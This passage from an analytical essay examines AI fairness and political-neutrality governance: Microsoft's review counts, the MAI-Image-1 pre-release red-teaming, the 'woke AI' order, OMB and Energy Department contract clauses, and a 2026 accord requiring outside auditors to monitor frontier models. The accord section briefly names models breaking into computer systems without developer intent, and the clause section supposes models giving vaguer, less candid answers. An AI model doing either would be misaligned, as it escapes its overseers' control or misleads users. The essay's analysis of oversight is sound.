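Nearly 30% of that year's 450 or so cases (about 135) were systems built for a particular customer. Of these, nearly 21% (about 28) concerned healthcare and life sciences, and 10% (about 14) concerned financial services. Allocation gaps could do real damage in both fields by denying someone treatment or a loan. With so few cases, Microsoft could publish a line on the outcome of each without naming the customer.

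It also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features, or about ten every working day. Each review counts equally in the total, although some may have taken weeks and others an hour.

In its account of the reviews, Microsoft doesn't say how many releases reviewers changed, delayed or stopped, so the total number of reviews doesn't show how much effect they had. A company could report 2,500 reviews whether its reviewers demanded changes to 400 products and blocked 20, or approved every product unchanged.

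Even the number of blocked products would be hard to interpret, because a low number might mean that reviewers are weak or that product teams know the rules and drop bad ideas early. It would help more if Microsoft published how many products changed, which risk prompted each change and whether a later test showed an improvement. For fairness, that would mean reporting the gap between groups before and after the review.

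One of Microsoft's case studies describes changes made before the release of its image generator, MAI-Image-1. Testers first ran the model without safety filters and found that it could produce some harmful pictures. They then turned the filters on, examined what still got through and added more detectors. They also noticed that the model might draw children when a user asked only for "people jumping on a trampoline", so they made the filter stricter and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures.

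Testing can evidently change a Microsoft product before the public sees it. But any company that sells an image generator has strong legal and commercial reasons to prevent sexual images of children, whether or not it has responsible AI principles. The changes in this case study don't concern fairness between groups.

### Political neutrality as a contract term

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which made political neutrality a condition of selling language models to US agencies. It contains two principles:

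- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be nonpartisan. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

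The word "intentionally" weakens the second principle, because much of chatbots' political slant seems to come from later training, and often nobody can show that the developer intended it. The exception for judgements that users can see also allows a company to give its model openly partisan instructions.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, wrote the detailed rules. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), OMB's memo M-26-04, requires agencies to put the principles into every new contract for a language model. Where feasible, agencies should also add them to existing contracts before extending them. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules and give staff a way to report answers that violate the principles. The memo doesn't cover national security systems, and it expires in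 December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

Agencies must request at least four things from a company that wants to sell them a model: its acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; guidance for users; and a way for users to complain about answers. OpenAI and Anthropic were already publishing system cards for their models. A company could supply all four without having tested its model for political bias.

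An agency can ask for more if it thinks the planned use requires it. The optional items include system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, changes made to satisfy foreign governments, and the results of bias tests. But OMB advises against demanding sensitive technical data, such as a model's numerical weights.

OMB doesn't say which principle should take priority when truth-seeking and neutrality conflict. It says only that truth-seeking will probably matter more for some tools, such as one that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

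### How one department wrote the clause

The US Department of Energy added the rules to its contracts in May 2026, about two months after OMB's deadline. The department's clause, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), is much stricter than OMB's minimum.

| | OMB memo | Energy Department clause |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | No partisan judgements that are both intentional and hidden from users | Default answers must not favour or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint |
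| Bias tests | Agencies may ask for results | Contractor must run tests, update them and supply summaries on request |
| Demographic bias | Not named | Included in the tests |
| Pass mark | None | None |
| Publication of results | Not required | Not required |
| If the model falls short | Termination if the vendor refuses to correct it | Time to fix the problem, then withheld payment, suspended use or termination |

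Under this clause, a contractor can't excuse a systematic slant as accidental. The government also has a say in which tests the contractor uses, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic chose every aspect of their own tests.

An order against "woke AI" has led to a contract that requires tests for demographic bias. This requirement goes further than the 2023 commitment with "bias and discrimination" in its title, and the department can refuse to pay a company that breaks the contract.

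The clause could also make a model less candid. Suppose an official asks whether burning coal warms the climate. Someone could complain about a plain "yes" because it disadvantages the opposite viewpoint. The clause also requires factual and accurate answers, so the contractor would have a good defence, but a nervous contractor might still prefer a vaguer answer.

The clause applies only where AI is a predominant part of what the Department of Energy is buying. It also does not cover the management and operating contracts under which outside organisations run most of the department's laboratories. The department has promised separate guidance for those contracts.

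These rules let agencies enforce neutrality by withholding payment or ending a contract, but neither OMB nor the department gives an example of an agency doing so. Because there is no pass mark, an agency that wanted to act would first have to decide how much slant to allow.

### Did the order produce the neutrality tests?

The July order is a less convincing explanation for OpenAI's and Anthropic's neutrality tests when considered over a longer timeline, though it is an obvious one because both companies published their tests within four months of it.

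| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | OpenAI's first Model Spec discusses how models should approach controversial topics |
| January 2025 | An earlier Trump order calls for AI free from ideological bias |
| February 2025 | Anthropic begins to assess its models for political bias |
| April 2025 | Meta says it wants to remove bias from its Llama models |
| July 2025 | Trump signs the order on "woke AI" |
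| October 2025 | OpenAI publishes its neutrality test |
| November 2025 | Anthropic publishes its automated test |
| December 2025 | OMB issues its memo |

The July order can't have caused Anthropic to start testing, because the company had started five months earlier. The order also can't explain why OpenAI took an interest in the subject. But Anthropic's first assessments came after the January order and a change of president, so they don't show that the company would have tested its models without political pressure.

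The order may well have affected what the companies did next. Anthropic replaced its manual checks with a published, automated comparison of rival models. A company that hoped to sell to the government had a good reason to do that in autumn 2025, but automated tests also take less work to repeat, and a high score is good publicity.

Companies that publish workable tests may in turn influence the government rules they later have to follow. OMB's example of a useful bias test is "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics", which closely resembles the method Anthropic had published a month earlier. Researchers had long used paired prompts to study bias, though, so OMB could have got the idea elsewhere.

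Comparing developers that sell to US agencies with those that don't would measure the effect better. If only those that sell to agencies had begun publishing neutrality scores after July 2025, the order would be a much more likely cause.

The effect of law is easier to see in disclosures about training data. Microsoft had a principle of transparency long before California and the European Union required developers to describe their training data, but it cites both sets of rules as reasons for recently changing its templates for data summaries and model cards. It also says that it published a data summary for MAI-Image-1 before California's law took effect, although the AI Accountability Lab's tally of European summaries lists none for that model. By contrast, a company can shorten a voluntary promise whenever it likes, as Google did when it reworded its principles in 2025.

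### Will the new auditors check fairness?

The accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 has four layers, according to Mascellino. Each company should have controls that monitor its most advanced models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor that assesses whether they work, and a board committee that oversees all of this. The accord lists the risks of cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems without their developers intending it. Mascellino does not mention fairness between groups or political neutrality in describing the two-page text.

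The accord doesn't apply to Microsoft, which has the most detailed public rules on fairness but didn't sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding" for the companies that did sign, a phrase the Free Press Journal also used in its headline, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are to hire their outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They have also set dates in January for standards on controls and for board reviews. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the auditors. Desai has an interest in the answer as head of Schellman, which sells such audits and examined IBM's training data. The question is still reasonable, because the company pays the auditor and an auditor who is too strict may lose the contract.

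The January standards could still cover fairness, depending on how they define "alignment". The companies agreed to monitor their models' alignment as well as their capabilities, and the term usually means whether a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI intends its models to be objective, and Anthropic wants Claude to be even-handed. If the standards define alignment by what companies have published about their models' behaviour, an auditor would have to test for political slant. If they define it only by hacking and weapons, an auditor could do a thorough job without testing for political slant or comparing a model's error rates between groups of people.
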